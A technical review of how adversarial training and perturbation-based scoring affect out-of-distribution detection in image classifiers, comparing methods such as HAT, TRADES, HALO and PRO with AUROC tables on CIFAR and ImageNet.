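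With MSP on CIFAR-10, the transformer's clean AUROC is 0.975, compared with 0.735 for AT and 0.770 for HAT. These gaps of 0.24 and 0.21 are probably larger than the drop caused by adversarial training itself, because vision transformers are usually pretrained on a much larger image dataset, which helps detection a lot. In the matched comparison by Augustin and colleagues, ID-only training lowered clean AUROC on CIFAR-10 by only about 0.05, though with a smaller budget under a different norm.

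The attacked results for these detectors aren't a good baseline either. Under the In attack, the transformer with MSP gets 0.448 and AT gets 0.462, which makes adversarial training look almost useless. One reason for the near tie is that the transformer separates clean ID inputs from clean outliers so well that its ID scores have further to fall before they mix with the outliers' scores. The gap is wider under Both, where the transformer falls to 0.002 and AT to 0.174.

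The attack may also have been too weak against the transformer. With OpenMax, its AUROC under the In attack was 0.339 at 4/255 and 0.346 at 8/255. An ideal attacker never does worse with a larger budget, so the attack must have missed better perturbations at 8/255.

The result for OpenGAN's feature-based version looks more suspicious. With no defence, it gets 0.266 under Both, better than any of the AT scores, while the pixel-based version gets 0.000. Following OpenGAN's guidelines, Azizmalayeri and colleagues evaluated it in training mode, where each image's score depends on the other images in its batch. They note that this leaks information between test images. Training mode may also have interfered with the attack.

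As with OSAD, the attacked AUROCs for AT and HAT are upper limits. Azizmalayeri and colleagues judged ten steps enough for HAT too, but report no such check for AT. A stronger attack would matter most for the figures just above 0.5.

Their paper leaves out error bars on the grounds that they would be too small to see. It's unclear whether they retrained the networks to check this. Repeating the attack on one network doesn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

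### A replication with 40 attack steps

Lyons Keenan and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in 2025, with a more uniform design. They used each method to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, generally for 50 epochs. The attack had the same budget but took 40 steps. They trained their ID-only network with TRADES, which is HAT without the helper term, and used no extra images. They scored inputs with GEN, a generalised form of the entropy of the class probabilities.

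Four outlier sets appear in both studies. Each cell gives the clean, In, Out and Both AUROCs.

| Outliers | AT, OpenMax | HAT, OpenMax | TRADES, GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.796 / 0.444 / 0.439 / 0.160 | 0.805 / 0.579 / 0.606 / 0.368 | 0.717 / 0.573 / 0.586 / 0.445 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.810 / 0.460 / 0.455 / 0.165 | 0.831 / 0.616 / 0.647 / 0.406 | 0.770 / 0.625 / 0.641 / 0.492 |
| Places365 | 0.825 / 0.482 / 0.493 / 0.189 | 0.847 / 0.641 / 0.678 / 0.438 | 0.781 / 0.641 / 0.640 / 0.492 |
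| MNIST | 0.804 / 0.488 / 0.729 / 0.396 | 0.750 / 0.538 / 0.669 / 0.452 | 0.516 / 0.383 / 0.459 / 0.336 |

On the three photographic sets, TRADES and HAT perform similarly under one-sided attacks, and TRADES does better under Both. This makes it less likely that HAT's lead over AT came mainly from extra data or the helper term, since the TRADES network had neither. Differences in the score and the attack objective could also explain part of the gap, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues pushed the output probabilities towards or away from equality and did not attack GEN itself.

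The extra steps probably made little difference. On their own HALO network, raising the number of steps from 10 to 120 lowered the average AUROC under Both only from 0.622 to 0.618.

Averaged over all six of their outlier sets (the four above, house numbers and textures), the main comparison looks like this:

| Training | Clean | In | Out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ID, clean outliers | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
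| TRADES (ID only) | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| ALOE | 0.765 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.359 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

Training on in-distribution data alone again outperforms ALOE under attack, this time with the same architecture and no extra data. In the Both setting, TRADES does better than ALOE on every outlier set except handwritten digits.

But HALO shows that ALOE is a poor guide to what outliers can add. HALO uses the HAT loss on ID images and adds two terms for each training outlier $u$:

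$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(u)\,\|\,\mathcal{U}\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(u)\,\|\,p(u+\delta)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ assigns equal probability to every class. The first term lowers confidence on clean outliers, and the other keeps the output steady when an attacker perturbs them. Compared with TRADES, HALO gains 0.157 under Both and 0.191 on clean images. The helper term may contribute a little, but varying its weight had no clear pattern of effects, so most of the gain presumably comes from the outliers. ALOE had combined its outliers with the weaker ID recipe. The training outliers were ImageNet pictures, which probably helped with TinyImageNet, another subset of ImageNet, even though the two sets don't overlap.

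Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that classifier robustness isn't enough for detection. In their toy example, a small network separates two ID classes and some outliers in a plane. After training with perturbed ID points and clean outliers, the network resisted attacks on ID points, but perturbed outliers still got past the detector. Their results on photographs don't show this imbalance. For the TRADES network, the In attack lowered AUROC by 0.144 on average and the Out attack by 0.115, so attacking outliers again did no more damage than attacking ID images. The conclusion that ID-only training gives too little protection still holds, since AUROC after such training exceeds 0.5 under Both only on house numbers (0.518).

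With CIFAR-100 as ID data, none of the methods they tested, including HALO, exceeded 0.5 under Both. They suspect that something besides the larger number of classes is responsible.

They also tried seven scores on the HALO network, including energy, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues had left out. Energy had a slightly higher AUROC than MSP under Both (0.627 against 0.618), but its lack of a guarantee could still matter, because the attack's objective was based on the class probabilities and so did not directly target changes in energy that leave those probabilities the same. The relative Mahalanobis distance had the lowest AUROC of the seven, both on clean images (0.832) and under Both (0.596), although the researchers acknowledge that the attack was not optimal for it.

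## Clean detection on ImageNet as adversarial training gets stronger

Azizmalayeri and colleagues had no ordinary classifier that matched their adversarially trained ones, so we can't tell from their CIFAR results how much adversarial training worsens clean detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) made a matched comparison on ImageNet in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They collected 56 ResNet-50s that were trained on ImageNet alone and differ only in training method. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network against eight sets of outliers, without any adversarial attack.

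In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained fifteen of these networks from scratch for 90 epochs each, with a three-step attack on the training images. The networks differ only in the attack's norm and budget. One has a budget of zero, which amounts to ordinary training, so it serves as the control.

### The cost at each training budget

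The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists the per-pixel budgets as plain numbers from 0.5 to 8. These are multiples of 1/255, the unit Salman and colleagues use, and the accuracies in the two papers agree to within 0.1 percentage points. The last column is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training budget | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 | Calibration error |
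|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 75.9% | 0.889 | 42.3% | 3.5% |
| Euclidean, 0.01 | 75.7% | 0.885 | 44.4% | 3.0% |
| Euclidean, 0.03 | 75.9% | 0.884 | 45.0% | 2.8% |
| Euclidean, 0.05 | 75.6% | 0.889 | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| Euclidean, 0.1 | 74.9% | 0.885 | 44.5% | 2.2% |
| Euclidean, 0.25 | 74.2% | 0.879 | 47.0% | 1.8% |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | 73.2% | 0.875 | 48.1% | 1.6% |
| Euclidean, 1 | 70.5% | 0.860 | 51.6% | 3.4% |
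| Euclidean, 3 | 62.9% | 0.799 | 65.7% | 9.1% |
| Euclidean, 5 | 56.2% | 0.745 | 71.3% | 12.7% |
| Per pixel, 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 0.873 | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Per pixel, 1/255 | 72.1% | 0.859 | 53.0% | 2.8% |
| Per pixel, 2/255 | 69.1% | 0.834 | 59.0% | 4.8% |
| Per pixel, 4/255 | 63.9% | 0.803 | 65.5% | 8.9% |
| Per pixel, 8/255 | 54.6% | 0.706 | 73.2% | 13.3% |

Each AUROC and FPR95 is a mean of 168 results, one for every pairing of a detector with an outlier set. Within each mean, the AUROCs have a standard deviation of about 0.10 across pairings. This doesn't measure how much the mean would change with a second training run.

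Adversarial training with small budgets barely reduces clean detection. Up to a Euclidean length of 0.1, mean AUROC stays between 0.884 and 0.889 with no consistent trend, and differences of that size could easily be training noise, since there is only one network per budget. (The original ResNet-50, from a separate training run, gets 0.891.) At a length of 0.5, or 0.5/255 per pixel, AUROC still drops by less than 0.02, and accuracy drops by two to three points.

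AUROC falls faster at larger budgets. Going from zero to 4/255 lowers AUROC by 0.086 and accuracy by 12 points. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers AUROC by another 0.096, although accuracy falls by only 9 points. FPR95 worsens noticeably at smaller budgets. At a length of 1, AUROC has dropped by just 0.03, but the average detector accepts 52% of outliers at the usual threshold, up from 42%.

At a length of 3, all the detectors together lose an average of 0.090 AUROC, close to the 0.084 that MSP lost when Augustin and colleagues trained on restricted ImageNet at a length of 3.5.

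The Euclidean budgets are large compared with those on CIFAR, but they are spread over far more pixels. Krumpl and colleagues test at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values per image. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over these values changes each by a third of a brightness level, compared with 2.3 levels on a CIFAR image. The small drop in clean detection at 0.5 on ImageNet is therefore not evidence that robust training harms detection less on larger images.

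The two norms can be compared at one pair of budgets, a Euclidean budget of 3 and a per-pixel budget of 2/255. Changing every value by 2/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 3.04, so the Euclidean budget allows nearly every perturbation that the per-pixel budget does, and many more. The network trained with the Euclidean budget has the lower AUROC, 0.799 compared with 0.834 for the per-pixel budget.

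### Which detectors and outliers lose the most

Detectors differ widely around these averages. Krumpl and colleagues plot AUROC against accuracy for each one. Over the accuracy range of the adversarially trained networks, the slope is steep for confidence-based scores such as MSP and GEN, but modest for nearest-neighbour distance and for fDBD, which uses the distance from an image's features to the classifier's decision boundaries. Someone who has to use a strongly robust backbone can therefore avoid part of the loss in detection performance by choosing a different score.

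Poorly chosen detector parameters are unlikely to explain the losses, because Krumpl and colleagues tuned any adjustable ones on a validation set that contained both ID images and outliers. A user without outliers for tuning might well do worse than the table suggests.

The eight outlier sets fall into four groups:

- Near: two sets of photographs whose subjects resemble ImageNet classes (SSB-Hard and NINCO).
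- Far: wildlife from iNaturalist, textures, and the varied photographs of OpenImage-O.
- Extreme: handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.
- Synthetic: artificial images that test for specific weaknesses, such as a failing sensor.

Detection gets worse as accuracy falls in all four groups. Across the 56 networks, results vary least on the near outliers and most on the extreme and synthetic ones. The wide variation on extreme outliers is a little surprising, because a digit looks nothing like an ImageNet photograph. Near outliers are hard for every network, so detection on them has less room to get worse. The spread includes the 41 networks from outside the adversarial series, so it is only weak evidence about adversarial training.

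The spread of FPR95 gives firmer evidence that the damage at 8/255 is widespread. The mean there is 73.2% and the standard deviation over the pairings is 16.3 points. Cantelli's inequality limits how many values can lie far below a mean when the standard deviation is known. Applied here, it implies that at most about 10% of the 168 pairings can have an FPR95 of 25% or less:

$$\frac{16.3^2}{16.3^2 + (73.2-25)^2} \approx 0.10.$$

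So at this budget, even the easier outliers get past most of the detectors in large numbers.

GRAM, a detector from 2020, is among the steadiest. It compares the correlations between an input's feature channels, at several depths of the network, with those of the training images. Averaged over all the training methods, its AUROC is only 0.017 lower than on the original ResNet-50, and fDBD's is 0.022 lower. *One Model, Many Behaviors* suggests that GRAM is steady because a network's earlier layers often separate simple outliers, such as digits, better than its last layer does. The paper suggests this for all 56 networks as a group, but it seems plausible for the adversarially trained ones too.

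### Is lower accuracy the cause?

Accuracy and mean AUROC fall together in the table, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the fifteen networks. Krumpl and colleagues report only 0.38 for the adversarially trained group because they correlate accuracy with the separate results for each detector and outlier group, and differences between detectors and between outliers weaken the correlation. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't identify the cause, since the training budget changes along with accuracy and could be lowering both.

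One way in which accuracy could matter is simple. Detectors often mistake ID images that the network misclassifies for outliers, and a less accurate network misclassifies more of them. The size of this effect follows from the definition of AUROC. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $A_c$ the AUROC for correctly classified ID images against outliers, and $A_w$ the AUROC for wrongly classified ones. A randomly chosen ID image belongs to the first group with probability $a$, so

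$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_c + (1-a)\,A_w.$$

If accuracy falls by $\Delta a$ while $A_c$ and $A_w$ stay the same, AUROC falls by $\Delta a\,(A_c - A_w)$. Krumpl and colleagues measured $A_c$ and $A_w$ and found that $A_c - A_w$ averages roughly 0.10. They also give separate figures for three detectors, averaged over all 56 networks and the four outlier groups. The last column below shows the fall in AUROC that the formula predicts from the 21-point fall in accuracy between the control and 8/255.

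| Score | AUROC, correctly classified | AUROC, wrongly classified | Expected loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.049 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.011 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.000 |
| Average of 21 detectors | gap of about 0.10 | | 0.021 |

The actual loss at 8/255 is 0.183, and the larger share of misclassified images explains only about an eighth of it. The gap between $A_c$ and $A_w$ may be wider on strongly robust networks than on the average network, but it would have to reach 0.86 to account for the whole loss. The AUROC for misclassified images would then be at most 0.14, far worse than chance, even if the detectors separated correctly classified images perfectly. Most of the loss must therefore come from a fall in $A_c$ and $A_w$ themselves. Krumpl and colleagues find that both decline as accuracy drops below the baseline.

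The calculation helps explain the differences between detectors. MSP depends heavily on whether the prediction is correct. It separates right from wrong predictions on ID images with an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.632 for nearest neighbours and 0.500 for GRAM. The extra errors therefore account for some of MSP's steeper decline.

Networks outside the adversarial series show that higher accuracy does not always come with better detection. One ResNet-50 was trained only on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset designed to discourage reliance on texture. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images is 60.2%, lower than that of the adversarially trained network at a length of 3, but its mean AUROC is higher, at 0.847 compared with 0.799. The most accurate of the 56 networks, trained with a modern recipe called TorchVision 2, classifies 80.9% of images correctly but has a mean AUROC of 0.743,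 about the same as the adversarially trained network with 56.2% accuracy.

Other comparisons show little difference. A network trained with diffusion-like noise (67.3% accuracy) has a mean AUROC of 0.842, and one with a short run of self-supervised training (69.0%) has 0.841. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 has nearly the same AUROC, 0.834, with 69.1% accuracy. At moderate budgets, then, adversarial training may reduce detection only slightly more than other methods that lower accuracy by the same amount. The stylised network suggests that the loss at larger budgets is specific to adversarial training, though a single network is weak evidence.

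A different explanation is that adversarial training removes fine detail that detectors need from the features. But the features do not become uninformative about unfamiliar images in general. Salman and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained only a new last layer to classify CIFAR images. The network trained at 8/255, which has the worst detection results in the table, reached 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.2% and 55.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

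That result partly reflects the low resolution of CIFAR. For most of their other datasets, Salman and colleagues got the best results with much smaller budgets, and they suspect that strong adversarial training does more harm on tasks that depend on finer detail. The new last layer also learns from labelled examples of the new classes, which a post-hoc detector never has. Some of the information that separates outliers from ID images may remain in the robust features without affecting the scores.

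### Confidence and logit margins

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the poorer detection partly to smaller logit margins, meaning the largest logit exceeds the others by less. They state that adversarial training compresses these margins, but they measured logits on the original ResNet-50 and three networks trained with recipes that raise accuracy, not on adversarially trained networks. Two of the recipes, MixUp and CutMix, combine pairs of training images, and the third, TorchVision 2, uses both with further regularisation. With iNaturalist as outliers and the largest logit as the score, FPR95 was 31% on the original network, 58% with MixUp, 71% with CutMix and 78% with TorchVision 2. The logits of ID images and outliers were also closer together and overlapped more with these recipes than on the original network.

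Compressing the logits does not by itself affect detection, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If adversarial training halved every logit, a detector based on the largest one would perform exactly as before. The explanation requires the logits of ID images and outliers to overlap more, with the gap between the two groups shrinking relative to the spread within each. This may well happen in adversarially trained networks, but confirming it would require plots of their logits at each budget.

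There is good evidence that robust networks are less confident than ordinary ones. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary networks of the same architectures. Most were CIFAR networks. The robust networks were consistently less over-confident, measured by average confidence on wrong predictions, even on clean images.

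A network can become less over-confident while its confidence becomes slightly worse at separating correct from wrong predictions. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Grabinski and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.933 for this separation in an ordinary wide residual network, and 0.885 and 0.897 in two adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. On ImageNet, too, the ordinary network was the most over-confident of the group, but its confidence was the best guide to its errors on clean images. These tests contain no outliers, so they don't directly measure out-of-distribution detection.

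The results of Augustin and colleagues are more relevant to the question, because their ID-only training raised the mean MSP of clean outliers on restricted ImageNet. The same effect in the ResNet-50 series would explain a good part of MSP's decline as a detector, whereas a general fall in confidence would not.

### A conflict over calibration

Grabinski and colleagues also report that robust ImageNet networks have a lower calibration error than ordinary ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* shows this only at small perturbation budgets. The error falls from 3.5% to a low of 1.2% at 0.5/255, then rises to 8.9% at 4/255 and 13.3% at 8/255. The two papers even seem to share a network, since Grabinski and colleagues used a ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues whose accuracy matches that of the network trained at 4/255.

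The likely reason is that they calculate the error differently. Let $c$ be the confidence and $P(c)$ the share of correct predictions among images with that confidence. Grabinski and colleagues define a family of errors,

$$\mathrm{ECE}_q = \left(\mathbb{E}\,\big|c - P(c)\big|^q\right)^{1/q},$$

where $q = 1$ gives the usual average gap and a large $q$ gives most of the weight to the worst confidence levels, however few images they contain. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on clean images, they report a mean error of 0.67. This can't be the usual average. The gap $|c - P(c)|$ is never larger than $(1-c) + (1-P(c))$, so with $q = 1$ the error is at most one minus the mean confidence, plus one minus the accuracy. A network with 95% accuracy and a mean confidence of 95% can't exceed 0.10. Most of these networks are about that accurate, and Grabinski and colleagues describe them as highly confident.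 Their figures therefore probably reflect a few badly calibrated confidence levels, and their ranking of networks needn't match that of Krumpl and colleagues.

The findings on confidence are compatible if we distinguish over-confidence from under-confidence. An ordinary network tends to be over-confident. Adversarial training fits the network's confidence to perturbed images, on which it makes more mistakes, so its confidence on clean images falls too. A small reduction corrects the over-confidence, but a larger one makes the network under-confident. The error in the table would therefore fall and then rise, while over-confidence keeps falling.

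The figures at 4/255 fit this account. Grabinski and colleagues measured an accuracy of 64% on clean images and 42% under PGD at that budget. If the network is under-confident at every confidence level, a calibration error of 8.9% implies an average confidence of 55% on clean images, between the two accuracies. But Krumpl and colleagues don't report the sign of the error, so the under-confidence is an inference.

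Calibration is a poor guide to detection. The network trained at 0.5/255 had a calibration error two thirds lower than the control's, but its AUROC was slightly worse. Krumpl and colleagues include a network whose spatial filters stayed at their random starting values. Its calibration error is 2.9%, lower than the control's, but its mean AUROC is 0.798. The network adversarially trained with perturbations of length 3 has about the same mean AUROC and a calibration error of 9.1%.

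### One architecture and no attacker

All these drops are for a ResNet-50, and they may be larger or smaller on other networks. When Salman and colleagues trained several architectures at 4/255, accuracy fell by 17 points on the smaller ResNet-18, by 12 on the ResNet-50 and by 9 on a ResNet-50 twice as wide. If detection follows accuracy as closely on other architectures as it does in the table, wider networks should lose less detection performance. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers, but none of them were adversarially trained.

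Clean AUROC is only an upper bound on a detector's AUROC under an ideal attack, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. On the network trained at 8/255, the average over the 21 detectors can therefore be at most 0.706 under such an attack, whatever the attack budget. The control's upper bound is 0.889, but attacks on the score push ordinary networks far below their bounds. For an attack of a given size, the best training budget probably lies in between, where the scores are steady enough and the clean separation is still large.

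The smallest training budgets in the series, which harm clean detection least, may offer little protection. A budget of 0.5/255 is half a brightness level, less than the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store. Training at 1/255 covers that change but already raises the mean FPR95 on clean images from 42% to 53%. Salman and colleagues have released all their networks, so other researchers could attack the same detectors across the series and measure how much robustness each budget provides.

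## Sensitivity to perturbation used as a detection signal

A detector can itself perturb an image and use the score's response as evidence. Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO), which Chen, Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes a few gradient steps to lower each image's score before comparing it with the threshold. They report that PRO works best on adversarially trained networks. This seems to conflict with *One Model, Many Behaviors*, where clean detection got worse as the adversarial training budget grew. The way the networks used with PRO were trained explains most of the conflict.

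### How PRO works

PRO tries to replace a score $s(x)$ with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of radius $r$:

$$s_{\text{PRO}}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} s(x+\delta).$$

It approximates this minimum as follows:

1. Record the score of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the score.
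3. Record the new score, and repeat step 2 up to seven times.
4. Return the lowest score on record.

The last step matters because a move against the gradient can overshoot. With large steps, many outliers' scores went up.

PRO's perturbations are tiny. One CIFAR-10 setting uses five steps of 0.001, measured in standard deviations of the pixel values. A standard deviation is about a quarter of the full pixel range, so the five steps together change a pixel by about a third of a brightness level. By comparison, the usual attack budget on CIFAR is eight levels.

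The method assumes that scores change more around outliers than around ID images. If so, the perturbation steps lower outlier scores more and widen the gap. Chen, Yeh and colleagues expect adversarial training to help because it puts a lower bound on the MSP of ID images but not of outliers. Their plots show that one gradient step changes MSP more for outliers than for ID images, even on ordinary networks. With more classes, the ID scores also change more, and on ImageNet many of them drop considerably.

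These plots exaggerate the useful difference, because softmax flattens out at high confidence. Suppose a two-class network's top logit leads by 6 for an ID image and by 1 for an outlier, and a perturbation cuts both leads by 0.5. The ID image's MSP falls from 0.998 to 0.996, and the outlier's from 0.731 to 0.622. The outlier's MSP falls about 70 times as much, but if every image's lead shrinks by 0.5, the ranking stays the same and so does AUROC. A larger fall in MSP alone is therefore weak evidence, and the case for PRO depends on its detection results.

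### The opposite step in ODIN

ODIN nudges the image to *raise* its score. For a small step of size $\epsilon$, the two methods compute approximately

$$s_{\text{ODIN}} \approx s + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x s\|_1, \qquad s_{\text{PRO}} \approx s - \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x s\|_1,$$

where $\|\nabla_x s\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute pixel gradients. ODIN helps if the score is steeper around ID images, and PRO helps if it is steeper around outliers. With the same score and the same images, both can't be true.

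But the methods use slightly different scores. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reports steeper gradients for CIFAR-10 images than for most outliers, using the logarithm of the softmax score at a temperature of 1,000. The softmax doesn't flatten out at that temperature, so ODIN's score can be steep around a confident ID image even where PRO with ordinary MSP is nearly flat.

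This is probably only part of the explanation, since PRO also seems to work at a temperature of 1,000. At that temperature, its FPR95 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 31.9%, compared with 48.2% for the energy score, which should rank images in much the same way.

ODIN's results are inconsistent. In the original experiments, it cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on a DenseNet with CIFAR-10 as ID data and cropped TinyImageNet images as outliers. On a wide residual network with the same data, AUROC rose only from 0.929 to 0.942. In the comparison by Chen, Yeh and colleagues, ODIN did much worse than plain MSP. Tuning may be one reason. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the original method searched for a separate step size for each outlier dataset, using images from that dataset. In the original paper, however, the choice of tuning outliers hardly mattered, so the difference may instead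 lie in the networks or the test outliers.

### Results on clean images

Chen, Yeh and colleagues tested PRO on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for outlier detection, using its validation set to choose the step size and number of steps. The default CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18, and its results are averaged over three training runs. The main "robust" network, LRR, is a single checkpoint with a different architecture. The figures below are averages over six outlier sets: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

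| Score | Default, FPR95 | Default, AUROC | LRR, FPR95 | LRR, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.2% | 0.898 | 32.9% | 0.916 |
| Mahalanobis | 38.1% | 0.879 | 66.8% | 0.749 |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.5% | 0.922 | 30.0% | 0.933 |
| ODIN | 63.8% | 0.863 | 68.7% | 0.788 |
| GEN | 41.0% | 0.903 | 42.9% | 0.921 |
| PRO with MSP | 31.4% | 0.901 | 26.4% | 0.916 |
| PRO with GEN | 29.6% | 0.918 | 19.8% | 0.950 |

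PRO with GEN on LRR is clearly the best combination, and it accepts fewer than half as many outliers as GEN alone. But the LRR backbone does not improve detection in general. Without PRO, it helps MSP a little but makes the Mahalanobis distance much worse, so that it accepts two thirds of the outliers. PRO also does not help against every outlier. On handwritten digits, adding it to MSP on LRR lowered AUROC from 0.941 to 0.920, presumably because the digits' scores were too stable for PRO to exploit.

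The large gain also comes from one checkpoint. On three other networks from the same source, adding PRO to GEN did very little:

| CIFAR-10 network | GEN, FPR95 | GEN, AUROC | PRO with GEN, FPR95 | PRO with GEN, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRR-CARD-Deck | 21.4% | 0.937 | 23.9% | 0.941 |
| Binary-CARD-Deck | 25.2% | 0.926 | 27.2% | 0.927 |
| AugMix | 24.2% | 0.932 | 23.9% | 0.934 |

FPR95 got slightly worse on two of the three. If robustness were what makes PRO work, one would expect a more consistent benefit.

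On CIFAR-100, PRO changed GEN's average AUROC by between −0.003 and +0.006 across five networks, including the default one. PRO also had little effect on the default ImageNet network, where it raised MSP's AUROC on near outliers from 0.760 to 0.769 but slightly lowered GEN's on both near and far outliers. Chen, Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that PRO loses its advantage on larger problems, and they attribute this to ID scores being less stable when there are many classes.

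### Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness

The PRO paper's abstract attributes its best CIFAR-10 result to a model "with adversarial training". But according to the paper's description of its experiments, the robust networks come mainly from RobustBench's leaderboard for common corruptions, which does not measure adversarial robustness.

Common corruptions are visible changes such as noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) measures robustness to them as average accuracy over a fixed set of corrupted images, with no attacker. Its adversarial leaderboards use AutoAttack to search for a perturbation that defeats the particular network, within a size limit such as 8/255. A network can do very well on the corruption test without having any defence against AutoAttack.

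Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, describe how they made LRR and the CARD-Decks. LRR stands for learning rate rewinding, a way of compressing a network. It trains the network, removes some of the weights, restarts the learning-rate schedule and trains again, several times over. To improve corruption robustness, they combined compression with one of two kinds of data augmentation:

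- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which they added to training images with a probability of one half.
- AugMix, which applies randomly chosen image operations and blends the results.

A CARD-Deck is an ensemble of compressed networks, half trained with each of two augmentations. The LRR checkpoint is presumably a single network trained with AugMix, since that was the paper's best single model.

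*AugMix* (2019) also penalises the classifier for giving different outputs on differently augmented versions of one image. The TRADES penalty is similar in form but uses a worst-case perturbation, while AugMix chooses its changes at random. LRR's compression and the two augmentations involve no search for a worst-case perturbation. Diffenderfer and colleagues list a rival method's "computationally expensive adversarial training procedure" as one of its disadvantages.

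Strong random noise doesn't replace a search for the worst-case perturbation. A standard deviation of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels, three times the usual attack budget of 8/255. But a worst-case perturbation within that budget can move a roughly linear score up to 17 times as far as the noise does. A network could therefore learn to ignore the noise and still be very easy to attack.

The lower bound on MSP doesn't support PRO's results on these networks either. The bound requires a low worst-case loss, which Chen, Yeh and colleagues don't report for any of the networks. Their experiments show that PRO can greatly improve clean detection on one compressed CIFAR-10 network trained with augmentation, but not that adversarial training caused the improvement. The architecture also changed, so it's difficult to attribute the improvement even to the augmentation.

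Croce and colleagues measured how well adversarially trained networks detect unperturbed outliers using MSP, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures as outliers. Networks trained against perturbations bounded per pixel generally did worse than the ordinary network, while those trained against perturbations bounded in Euclidean norm did about as well. RATIO did better, but it trains on perturbed outliers.

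They didn't apply PRO, and it is hard to predict whether PRO would recover the loss. Adversarial training should make the logits around ID images less sensitive, which would help. But Croce and colleagues found that most of the per-pixel networks were under-confident, so the MSP of an ID image would often be in the steep part of the softmax, where a perturbation could lower it a lot. We can't tell from attack results for adversarially trained networks, because an attacker raises outliers' scores and PRO lowers them. Running PRO on RobustBench's adversarially trained networks would be a fairly easy test, since they are available through the same library.

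### The same sensitivity under attack

If a small change to the pixels lowers a score, the opposite change raises it by about the same amount. So if an outlier's score is easy to lower, an attacker can also easily raise it. Chen, Yeh and colleagues nearly state this in their premise, since they define sensitivity as the largest *absolute* change in the score within the budget.

When PRO improves clean detection because outlier scores are unstable, the improvement is evidence against the underlying score's robustness. ALOE and RATIO train specifically to reduce this instability. If they removed it completely, PRO would have no signal to use.

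Taking the minimum could still offer some protection. Suppose that PRO found the exact minimum within radius $r$, and that the attacker's budget $\epsilon$ were no larger than $r$. The region that PRO searches around a perturbed outlier would then include the original outlier, so

$$s_{\text{PRO}}(x+\delta) \le s(x) \qquad \text{whenever } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \le r.$$

No attack could lift the outlier above its original, unperturbed score. The cost falls on ID images, because the attacker's perturbation and PRO's own add up:

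$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} s_{\text{PRO}}(x+\delta) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon+r} s(x+\delta).$$

On an ordinary network, ID scores would collapse under the combined budget. An adversarially trained backbone is the natural place to try a larger radius, but the guaranteed benefit looks small. With a radius of 4/255, an exact PRO would guarantee MSP on the HAT network an AUROC of about 0.560 when the attacker perturbs both ID and OOD inputs by 4/255. That figure is MSP's AUROC under the In attack at 8/255. HAT's scores already did about as well without PRO when both groups were perturbed by 4/255. PRO might do better than its guarantee.

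The actual method lacks even this guarantee. Its radius is far below the usual attack budgets, and a few gradient steps can miss the minimum, so an attacker could search for images where those steps fail.

Chen, Yeh and colleagues report no attack on the detector. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked PRO while comparing it with a detector of their own. They used OpenOOD's default CIFAR networks and 40 steps of PGD. The AUROCs on CIFAR-10 were:

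| Score | 2/255, In | 2/255, Out | 4/255, In | 4/255, Out | 8/255, In | 8/255, Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 0.720 | 0.569 | 0.524 | 0.241 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| PRO with GEN | 0.818 | 0.730 | 0.719 | 0.413 | 0.560 | 0.105 |
| ODIN | 0.691 | 0.526 | 0.504 | 0.259 | 0.248 | 0.056 |

PRO improves on GEN at every budget. It still falls below chance at 4/255 when the attacker perturbs outliers, and at 8/255 it ranks nearly all of them above the ID images. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, PRO makes almost no difference to GEN at 4/255 (0.240 against 0.232 for In, and 0.228 against 0.233 for Out).

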